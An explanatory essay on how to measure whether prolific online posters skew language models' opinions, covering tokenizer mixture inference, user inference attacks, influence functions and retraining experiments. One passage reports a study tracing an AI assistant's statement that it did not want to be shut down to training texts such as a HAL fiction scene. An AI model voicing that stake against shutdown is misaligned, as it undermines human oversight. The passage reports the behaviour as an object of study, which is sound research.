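### Estimating a corpus from its vocabulary

The order in which a tokenizer creates its tokens can reveal more than a few names. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used it to estimate how much of a tokenizer's sample came from each language or type of text. If the tokenizer joined pair m at some step, then m must have been at least as frequent as every other pair p at that step:

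Σ αᵢ × (count of m in category i) ≥ Σ αᵢ × (count of p in category i)

where αᵢ is the unknown share of category i. The researchers get the counts from example texts in each category. Every step of the tokenizer adds more of these inequalities, and a computer finds the shares that violate them least.

Suppose a sample contains only forum posts and news, and the tokenizer joined pair A, then B, then C. A occurs 12 times per thousand words in both kinds of text, and C occurs 10 times in both. B occurs 30 times in forum posts and twice in news, so its overall rate is 30α + 2(1 − α), where α is the share of forum posts. That rate must lie between 10 and 12, so α must be between 29 and 36 percent. Thousands of such comparisons can narrow the range much further.

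Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers built from known mixtures. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. With five kinds of English text (web pages, books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia), which share much more vocabulary, the error was a little over 1 point. They then estimated that 39 percent of the sample for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, that about 60 percent of the samples for GPT-3.5's and Claude's was code, and that books made up 7 to 26 percent of each sample they studied.

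In principle, the categories could be heavy and light posters. But two groups of Redditors write much more alike than Wikipedia and a novel do, so the errors would probably be larger than 1 point, and a single person's share of a corpus is far smaller than 1 point. The method also measures the tokenizer's sample, so it has the same limitation as the usernames.

### Testing for a person's writing

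User inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular person's writing. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) studied it as a threat to privacy. They asked whether someone with a few of your emails could find out if a company had trained a model on your other emails. Membership inference, an older and more common method, tests whether a model was trained on one particular text. User inference doesn't require any of the training texts, only other samples of the same person's writing.

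The researchers studied fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Their test compares the fine-tuned model with a reference model that didn't get this extra training. For m samples of a person's writing, x₁ to xₘ, the score is

(1/m) Σ log [ p(xᵢ) under the fine-tuned model / p(xᵢ) under the reference model ]

A high score means fine-tuning made the person's style, topics or favorite phrases easier to predict. The reference model is needed because some people's writing is easy for any model to predict.

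Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned small GPT-Neo models on half of the users in each of four datasets, then tried to distinguish these users from the other half. The last column gives the chance that a random user from the training half scores higher than one from the other half, which would be 50 percent with guessing.

| Dataset | Who counts as a user | Users | Median texts per user | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
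| Enron emails | Sender | 136 | 279 | 88% |
| News articles | Website | 2,839 | 87 | 66% |
| Scientific abstracts | First author | 16,511 | 30 | 57% |
| Reddit comments | Account | 5,194 | 144 | 56% |

The test barely worked on Reddit. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5 percent of users outside the training data, it caught only 7 percent of those in it. It worked much better on the Enron emails, which contain names, greetings and signatures, and caught 28 percent with the same rate of wrong flags. The news result concerns websites, each of which may have many writers, so it isn't evidence about individual authors.

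On the news data, models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters gave nearly the same result. Using 50 articles from each website instead of one raised the success rate from 62 to 68 percent.

### How much text makes an author detectable?

Kandpal and colleagues also worked out what the score should depend on. Let α be the author's share of the fine-tuning text. If the models had learned their training text perfectly, the author's average score would satisfy

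log α + KL < average score ≤ α × χ²

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and χ² both measure how much the author's writing differs from everyone else's. An author is easier to detect if this difference is large or if they wrote a large share of the text.

The reasoning is short. Suppose that a sample is r times as likely to come from this author as from the others. Adding the author to the training mixture multiplies the sample's probability by

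(1 − α) + αr = 1 + α(r − 1)

With r = 101, an author who supplied a share α of the training data makes the sample 1 + 100α times as probable. The average sender in the Enron experiment supplied about 1.5 percent of the training emails, which makes the sample about 2.5 times as probable. The average Reddit user supplied about 0.04 percent of the comments, which makes it only 4 percent more probable. Someone who wrote 6 million tokens of Dolma 3, more than all of Conan Doyle's fiction, would have supplied a millionth of the corpus and made the sample 0.01 percent more probable. A very distinctive phrase could make up for a tiny share, because r might then be in the millions, but only if the model had learned the phrase.

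The experimental results are consistent with this reasoning. When the researchers used six months of Reddit comments instead of four, more users entered the dataset, each user's share shrank, and the success rate fell from 60 to 56 percent.

Kandpal and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of text more directly with artificial users, made by inserting one short phrase into all of a real user's texts. On the news data, with a ten-token phrase and 100 articles per user in the fine-tuning set, the success rate of detection was 77 percent. When they limited each of these users to five articles, it fell almost to chance. Reddit showed a similar trend. Capping each author's text can therefore hide an author almost completely, at least in this setting. Researchers could also use a cap to help test for prolific-poster skew, by measuring the model's opinions with and without it. Kandpal and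 colleagues consider caps practical only for datasets with many users, since a smaller dataset would lose too much text.

Removing duplicate articles from each website lowered the success rate on the news data from 66 to 59 percent, so repetition was part of what made a website detectable. One site had about 3,000 copies of the same notice about care homes.

The Reddit data excludes the most extreme posters. To remove bots, the researchers dropped every account with more than 2,000 comments in the six months, along with accounts that had "bot" or "mod" in their names. They also dropped comments shorter than 250 tokens, then kept only accounts with at least 100 comments left. The remaining people wrote many long comments, but someone who posted 20 short comments a day would have been excluded. The 56 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the heaviest posters are detectable.

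### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Prolific posters would mostly influence a model during pretraining, where the test is harder to run. A fine-tuned model can be compared with the same model just before fine-tuning. A base model has no earlier version that learned everything except one person's posts, so a tester would have to use a different model as the reference. When Kandpal and colleagues did this with fine-tuned models, the success rate on Enron fell from 88 percent to 74 percent with GPT-2 as the reference and 78 percent with Meta's OPT. The reference model may also have trained on the same person's posts, which would hide the difference the test measures.

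The number of passes over the training data also matters. The researchers ran ten passes over their fine-tuning data and kept the version of the model that best predicted new text from the users in that data. Developers usually show a model most of its pretraining text only once or a few times.

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), for example, studies detection at a larger scale, but membership inference tests whether a model trained on particular texts. A tester would need results for many of a person's posts to estimate how much of their writing was in the corpus. Weak results for individual posts don't rule out detecting the person, since small signals can add up over thousands of posts.

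### Recognizing an author by style

A model can sometimes name the author of a text, as a base version of GPT-4 did with the blogger Gwern. This is stronger evidence than a token for a username, because the model has connected a way of writing with a name. But the connection may not come from the person's own posts, since other people quote well-known bloggers, reply to them and describe their views.

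"petertodd", another of the odd tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, shows why a single author is hard to detect. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* says the token almost certainly refers to Peter Todd, a cryptocurrency developer, and reports that GPT-3 often responded to it with text about Bitcoin and online disputes. A colleague of Rumbelow and Watkins concluded that the model had been trained on Todd's website and had learned what kind of posts he makes, though not consistently. But Todd was involved in plenty of online controversy, and much of what the model learned about him could also have come from people arguing with him.

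Kandpal and colleagues distinguish user inference from authorship attribution, the task of identifying which of several known people wrote a text. Success at one doesn't imply success at the other. A model given samples from five strangers might match a new text to the right stranger even if it never trained on their writing. Conversely, a model trained on 10,000 posts by one person might be unable to identify the author if the developers had removed the person's name.

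A single correct identification also gives no error rate. If a model names Gwern whenever it reads a long, well-referenced comment about statistics, it will be right about some of his comments and wrong about many other people's. A proper test would use new comments by many authors, both prolific and obscure, and count both correct and false identifications. If prolific authors were easier to recognize than equally famous people who wrote little, that would be some evidence that the amount of text mattered.

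### Detecting an author and measuring their influence

Even a perfect test for whether a person's writing was in the training data would not show that it changed the model's opinions. The traits that make someone easy to detect are often unrelated to their views. Adding one ten-token phrase to each of a user's Reddit comments raised the detection success rate from 56 to 65 percent, and the phrase could just as well have been an email signature as a political slogan.

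Influence on opinions can also be hard to detect. Suppose 1,000 prolific posters oppose a policy in ordinary language, using the same arguments as its other opponents. Together they might noticeably shift the model's default answer, but a test might not detect any one of them, because none writes distinctively and each supplies a tiny share of the text. Prolific-poster skew depends on the group's combined effect, so failing to detect individual members isn't evidence against it.

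The r/counting users are the opposite case. Six people posted so often that a tokenizer gave each of their usernames its own token, but they mostly posted numbers. Even if a model had trained on all 163,477 of davidjl123's posts, it would have learned almost nothing about his politics from them.

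## Why is it hard to attribute a model's tendency to a group of authors?

Suppose a base model supports a policy more often than the public does. To attribute this to prolific posters, researchers would have to show that the model would have answered differently if each person's text had counted equally.

Researchers usually can't tell which text prolific posters wrote. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) analyzed ten corpora but could count web domains in only five. Domains are also a poor substitute for authors. In one corpus, over 12 percent of the documents came from arxiv.org, which has many authors. Waight and colleagues could trace Chinese state media because they started from articles already known to follow government scripts. Nobody has published a similar collection of prolific posters' writing, though researchers could build one from a forum archive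 that keeps account names.

### What else could explain the difference?

Knowing who wrote each training document would not be enough to attribute a model's opinion to one group, because the model can learn the same opinion from many sources. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found that the corpora barely overlapped but had nearly the same political positions. If prolific posters make an argument that a million other people also make, a model can learn it from those other people.

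Facts are similarly redundant. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on a copy without the sentences that connected the two halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. Of the 3,221 facts that the full corpus supported, the first model got about 660 right, and the second still got roughly 400 of those 660 right. Some supporting sentences probably escaped the filter, but the models may also have learned from related text or guessed correctly.

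Prolific posters also differ from other people in what they write about, where and when. For example, a forum might have a politics section, where 60 percent of posters support a policy however often they post, and a hobby section, where 40 percent do. If prolific posters write only in the politics section and everyone else only in the hobby section, the two groups will seem to differ by 20 points. Yet removing the prolific posters' text would have the same effect on a model as removing the same amount of politics text by anyone else.

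Differences in when people posted cause the same problem. The Reddit posts in the first version of Dolma span more than 17 years, during which American support for same-sex marriage rose a great deal. If a forum's heaviest posters were most active in its early years, they could seem more conservative than its recent visitors even if the two groups agreed at any given time.

Writing style is harder to separate from opinion. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a study of texts about animal welfare, found that moralized and evaluative wording shifted a model more than concrete descriptions of the same scenarios. If prolific posters moralize more than others, each word they write could influence a model more, even if their opinions are the same.

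Tuning then changes the answers again, so a study of prolific posters should use base models where it can.

### How 14 points become 0.7

The effect also shrinks when a forum is only a small part of the corpus. In the forum of 100 posters, 42 percent of people support the policy, compared with 56 percent of the text. Suppose that this forum supplies 5 percent of a corpus's text about the policy, and that the rest of the text is evenly split. Support in the whole corpus is then

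0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 56 = 50.3 percent

If every poster in the forum had written the same amount, it would be

0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 42 = 49.6 percent

The 14-point skew within the forum moves the corpus by 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 points. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, reversing the answer scale moved one small tuned model's average answers by about 20 points, almost 30 times as much. Asking two models the same question in the same words only partly solves this problem, since the models may react differently to the wording.

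Sampling error would also be a problem if researchers collected yes-or-no answers instead of reading the models' probabilities. They would need about 40,000 answers from each of two models to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.35 points, half the size of the effect.

The 5 percent should be the forum's share of text *about the policy*, which could be much larger than its share of the corpus. A prompt can also increase the forum's weight. By Bayes' rule, if a prompt is 20 times as likely to appear in the forum as elsewhere, the forum's weight rises from 5 to 51 percent, and the skew in the answer rises from 0.7 to about 7 points. Researchers looking for an effect of forum posters should therefore include prompts that read like forum posts.

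### Searching the training text

Researchers have three main ways to connect a model's behavior with its training text: searching for matching text, estimating the effect of removing a text, and retraining the model without it.

Of the available methods, search takes the least computation. Elazar and colleagues built software that can count and search more than 35 terabytes of text on a single large computer. Ai2's infini-gram can count and search for phrases of any length. It sorts every position in a corpus by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words, then finds a phrase by looking up where it would fall in that order.

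*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to match a model's answers against its entire training data, which for one OLMo model was 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data, then keeps those made of the least common words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the paper's test, it keeps up to 23 stretches. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how many words they share with the prompt and the answer. The search took about 4.5 seconds.

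Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer. A model could have learned a phrase from any copy of it or put it together from other text. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus, were duplicates.

Exact matching also misses sources when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked on short snippets but did much worse than a competing method on those longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupted the match. A prolific poster who makes one argument in 5,000 different ways presents a similar difficulty.

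Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes a study of self-published bestsellers that shows why matches with existing books need a baseline. Rare expressions from existing books covered 41.6 percent of the text in bestsellers with substantial signs of AI writing, and 37.2 percent in those with no detected AI text. The first figure alone is therefore not strong evidence of borrowing. Ai2 also notes that finding a rare phrase in a few books doesn't prove where it originated or who wrote it.

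Opinions are even harder to trace by search, because an answer like "I'm against it" contains no distinctive phrase to search for. Search is more useful for measuring the corpus. With account names, researchers could find every post about a policy, label which side it takes, and calculate support both by share of words and by share of people. This would measure the skew in the text, but not its effect on a model.

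### Estimating the effect of removing a text

Influence functions address cause and effect more directly. They estimate how a model's output would change if training had left out one text, without retraining the model. For a text z and an output f, such as the probability of answering "for",

change in f ≈ (1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

where N is the number of training texts. Reading from the right, ∇L(z) is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make it worse at predicting z. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the training loss curves in every direction. Multiplying by its inverse turns that direction into an estimate of how the parameters would move if z were absent. Finally, ∇f converts the movement into a change in the output.

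H has one row and one column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it would have a billion billion entries. Researchers have to approximate it, and they do so in different ways.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters to estimate which training texts most influenced an AI assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the statement but were about unrelated subjects, including the Church of England. For the largest model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal seems lonely and pleads with its crew to stay.

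An attitude that a model expresses can therefore come from a character in a novel rather than from a person who holds it. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread over many texts rather than a handful. One would expect this if a model's opinions depend on the total amount of text on each side, but it also makes any one author's contribution small.

Their results are limited because they could search only a fraction of the pretraining text, and they calculated influence on pretrained models even though the assistant had also gone through tuning. They also acknowledge that influence functions match actual retraining poorly in neural networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters, but developers usually stop well before that, and many different sets may be equally good.

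### Do the estimates find the right texts?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this for pretraining by choosing facts and points of grammar that their models learned only when the relevant text was in the corpus, so a good method should rank that text highly. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences contained it. For facts, the best figures were 35 percent on one corpus and 26 percent on Wikipedia. With one method, two-thirds of the top sentences for Wikipedia facts mentioned only half of the fact, for example Paris without France.

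Attribution is harder when many documents teach a model the same thing. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. They varied the number of documents that expressed each fact in different words. With one document per fact, the TRAK method found the right document about 90 percent of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10 percent of them. For another method, EK-FAC, the success rate fell from 70 to 45 percent.

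This is discouraging for prolific posters, whose influence would come from repeating similar points. Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to how the methods score each token. If the model gives a training token a probability of p, the usual gradient is (1 − p) times the gradient of the log odds, an alternative measure. When p is 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth as large. The methods would therefore give almost no credit to a prolific poster's favorite phrase, which a model has learned to predict almost perfectly.

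A tiny score may be right for a single post, since deleting one of 5,000 similar posts changes little. But researchers make a mistake when they add up 5,000 tiny scores and conclude that the poster had no influence.

Switching to log odds and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method, averaged over the tests with invented facts. On a separate set of real facts, the researchers deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell by 46 percent when they ranked the documents with the improved version of EK-FAC, compared with 30 percent with the standard one. These tests used facts learned in fine-tuning, so the methods might do better or worse with opinions learned in pretraining.

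### Why estimates for large groups can fail

The standard estimate for a group of texts is the sum of the estimates for the individual texts. This sum can be badly wrong even for a model that simply matches the frequencies in its corpus.

Suppose the forum contains 100 equally long posts about the policy. Prolific posters wrote 80, of which 48 support it, and other people wrote 20, of which 8 support it. The model's support is 56 percent. Without the prolific posters' text, it would be 8/20 = 40 percent, a fall of 16 points. Influence functions give a different answer. Removing one supportive post lowers support by about 0.44 points, and removing one opposing post raises it by about 0.56. For the whole group, the estimate is

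48 × (−0.44) + 32 × 0.56 = −3.2 points

which is only a fifth of the true change. Each removal makes the remaining posts count for more, and the sum ignores this. If the group wrote a share s of the relevant text, the estimate in this simple model is 1 − s times the true change. The error is negligible for someone who wrote 1 percent of the text and enormous for a group that wrote 80 percent.

The correct figure for removing the prolific posters' text is 16 points, but prolific-poster skew is 14 points here. The two differ because removal gives prolific posters no weight, while counting each person equally would give them 10 percent. Even a method that estimated the effect of removal perfectly would therefore measure something slightly different from the skew.

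Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found a similar underestimate in practice. They removed groups that made up 0.25 to 25 percent of the training data, retrained simple statistical models without them, and compared the results with the estimates. The estimates were usually too small, sometimes by a lot, but they ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. If this pattern held for language models, influence functions could show that one group of authors mattered more than another, but not the size of either effect. The researchers' own counterexamples show that this pattern need not hold.

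Their study also contains a rare test of prolific authors. MultiNLI is a dataset of about 393,000 sentence pairs that records which paid worker wrote the second sentence of each pair. One worker wrote 35,000 of them. Koh and colleagues estimated each worker's total effect on a model that classifies whether two sentences agree, contradict each other or neither. The number of examples that a worker wrote did not predict the effect on the model's performance. The workers were following instructions and the model was very basic, so this is weak evidence about opinions. But it is a reason not to treat an author's share of the text as a measure of influence on every kind of behavior.

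Newer methods try to account for how texts interact. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of texts in a group, which is large when the two push the output in the same direction. In checks that involved retraining small models, none of them language models, the new estimates ranked groups much more accurately than the plain sum did.

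### Tests on toxicity and opinion

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether these methods can find the training texts responsible for a model's toxicity. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary chatbot conversations, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and had each method rank the examples. A harder version added safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of toxic requests.

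The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B and for two classifiers that simply read the text. A score of 1 means every unsafe example ranked above all the others, and a random ranking would score about 0.01.

| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Similarity of the model's internal activity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
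| LESS (gradients) | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Gradient product | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The look-alikes barely affected the classifiers' performance, but every method that used the model itself did much worse with them. Applied to a forum, such a method might attribute a model's toxicity to a moderator who calmly answers hundreds of insults, because the replies share the subject and vocabulary of the insults. Attribution was still somewhat useful, since the model became safer when Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained it.

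Tests involving opinions are rarer. *f-INE* (2025) adds 50 slanted instructions and answers about a public figure, such as Joe Biden, to a clean tuning set. The slanted answers give the model a negative attitude toward the person, which the researchers measure with ten two-choice questions. Because they planted the slanted texts, they know which ones an attribution method should find. Researchers have no such knowledge about real posters' opinions, which are also mixed with the same opinions from other people.

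In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) come closest to attributing a model's behavior to a known group of authors. They studied 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia pages by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add information about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as restaurant chains. In one test, they paired 36 of the group's passages with other passages from the same pages and used a gradient method to rank them by how much they mattered to Llama 3.1 8B. For questions about animal welfare, 68 percent of the top five passages were the group's. For other questions about the same companies and people, the figure was 52 percent, close to chance.

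They then fine-tuned a smaller model on 118 passages by the group and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. In each of five runs, the ten most influential passages for questions about animal welfare were all by the group. A model trained only on the group's passages also got better at predicting other animal welfare text. Its perplexity on that text, which is lower when a model predicts better, was 8.4, compared with 12.4 for a model trained on the random passages and 11.9 for the original model.

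These results show that text about animal welfare teaches a model about animal welfare, but not that it matters who wrote the text, because none of the comparison passages were animal welfare text by other people. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they measured how well the models predicted text, not what a chatbot would say. The group's passages also made up half of the fine-tuning data, but they would be a tiny fraction of a real corpus. Two of the three researchers work for animal advocacy groups, including the group under study, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

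The study's findings also differ from those of *Assert, don't describe* on which kind of text matters. The study's most influential edits tended to contain concrete details, such as the date by which a supermarket had promised to sell only cage-free eggs. *Assert, don't describe* found that moralized wording had more effect. Both may be right, since one measured how text affects a model's predictions and the other measured how it affects a model's reasoning.

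There are many attribution methods, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose one to fit a claim about the data and ignore contrary results from others. This risk is particularly serious for claims that a political group has skewed a chatbot. Researchers could reduce it by naming their method in advance or by reporting results from several.

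### Retraining without a group's text

The clearest test is to train a second model without the group's text and compare the two. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting the data, so a strong claim about a group needs this kind of test.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and one extra model is not enough, because two models trained on the same text will differ if their random starting values or the order of the text differ. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) demonstrates this with a small network trained on data about concrete. When researchers removed one example and retrained once, the result had almost no correlation with the prediction, because random variation between runs hid the effect. When they averaged over a very large number of runs, they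 did see the predicted shift. A group's text should have a larger effect than one example, but to detect a difference as small as 0.7 points, researchers would still need several runs of each model. Jiao and colleagues note that even approximate versions of this test can require hundreds of retrained models.

Researchers also have to decide whether to replace the text they remove. If they don't, the second model trains on less text and may be worse at everything. Replacing the text can avoid this, but the comparison then measures the effect of both the removed text and its replacement. If the replacement comes from a different site or decade, the problem of topics and dates also returns.

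### An experiment that would isolate the skew

A better experiment would change how much each author counts and keep everything else as similar as possible. It needs one large forum whose archive includes account names.

Suppose that 100,000 accounts wrote a billion tokens, and that the most active 10,000 wrote 80 percent of them. Researchers could build three corpora of 200 million tokens each:

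- The *token sample* draws posts at random, so that prolific posters supply about 80 percent of the text, as they do in the forum.
- The *equal-author sample* takes 2,000 tokens from every account, so that prolific posters supply 10 percent.
- The *matched sample* also limits prolific posters to 10 percent, but chooses posts so that its mix of topics and dates is the same as in the token sample.

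Researchers would train several models on each corpus from different random starting points, then compare the models' opinions and toxicity. If the forum's opinions resemble those in the 100-poster forum, a model that matches frequencies should support the policy 56 percent of the time after training on the token sample and 42 percent of the time after training on the equal-author sample.

If models trained on the matched sample support the policy 51 percent of the time, then 9 of the 14 points come from what prolific posters write about and when, and the other 5 come from what they say about the same topics at the same time. The 9 points are still an effect of unequal posting, because prolific posters influence a corpus partly by choosing what to discuss. But that effect would not show that prolific posters disagree with other posters.

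The equal-author sample uses only a fifth of the forum's text, because researchers can take no more from each account than the least prolific accounts have written. On real forums, many accounts have written far less than 2,000 tokens, so researchers would have to leave them out or take less from every account. Two hundred million tokens are also too few to train a capable language model from scratch. Researchers could continue pretraining an existing base model instead, but it may already have learned from the same forum, and the new text would have extra influence on the model because it came last.

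The results would be easier to interpret if the researchers removed bots and duplicate posts, so that automated accounts weren't counted as prolific people. A second, separately drawn token sample would show how much models differ when their corpora differ only by chance. The researchers should also measure support per word in each corpus before training, since a model can't learn a skew from text that doesn't have one. Someone with five accounts would still count as five people, and researchers can't reliably correct this using the archive.

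### Limits on each user's text for privacy

Privacy researchers already build datasets that limit how much each person contributes. They do this to achieve user-level differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a model would behave almost the same without any one person's text. In 2018, McMahan and colleagues trained language models on Reddit posts with this kind of guarantee, but they measured how well the models predicted the next word, not the models' opinions or toxicity.

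*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes the usual first step, which is to choose at most b examples from each user before training. The choice is harder when an example belongs to several people, as an email thread does, because dropping it changes the count for all of them. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) gives an algorithm designed to keep as many records as possible without letting anyone exceed b. Lowering b reduces the risk that a model memorizes a person's text, but it discards more data.

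The same limit would reduce prolific-poster skew. Suppose the 10 prolific posters in the forum of 100 wrote 80 posts each, and the other 90 wrote 200 in total, with none of them writing more than 10. With no limit, the skew is 14 points. The table shows the effect of different limits, if all posts are equally long.

| Limit per person | Posts kept | Prolific posters' share | Skew (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
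| None | 1,000 | 80% | 14 |
| 40 | 600 | 67% | 11.3 |
| 20 | 400 | 50% | 8 |
| 10 | 300 | 33% | 4.7 |

A limit of 10 posts removes two-thirds of the skew, but also 70 percent of the text. Losing that much text is one reason developers without a privacy requirement have little incentive to set such a limit.

The guarantee itself doesn't rule out skew, because it covers one person at a time and weakens as the number of people grows.

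*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) measures available data by the number of users instead of tokens, and assumes that each user can supply endless text. In that setting, a developer who wants more data has to find more people. The paper studies how privacy affects performance at different model sizes and budgets, and doesn't test whether counting people changes the opinions a model learns.

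Comparing a private model with an ordinary one would not isolate the effect of the limit, because private training also adds random noise. A fair comparison would use the same noise in both models, or none, and change only b.
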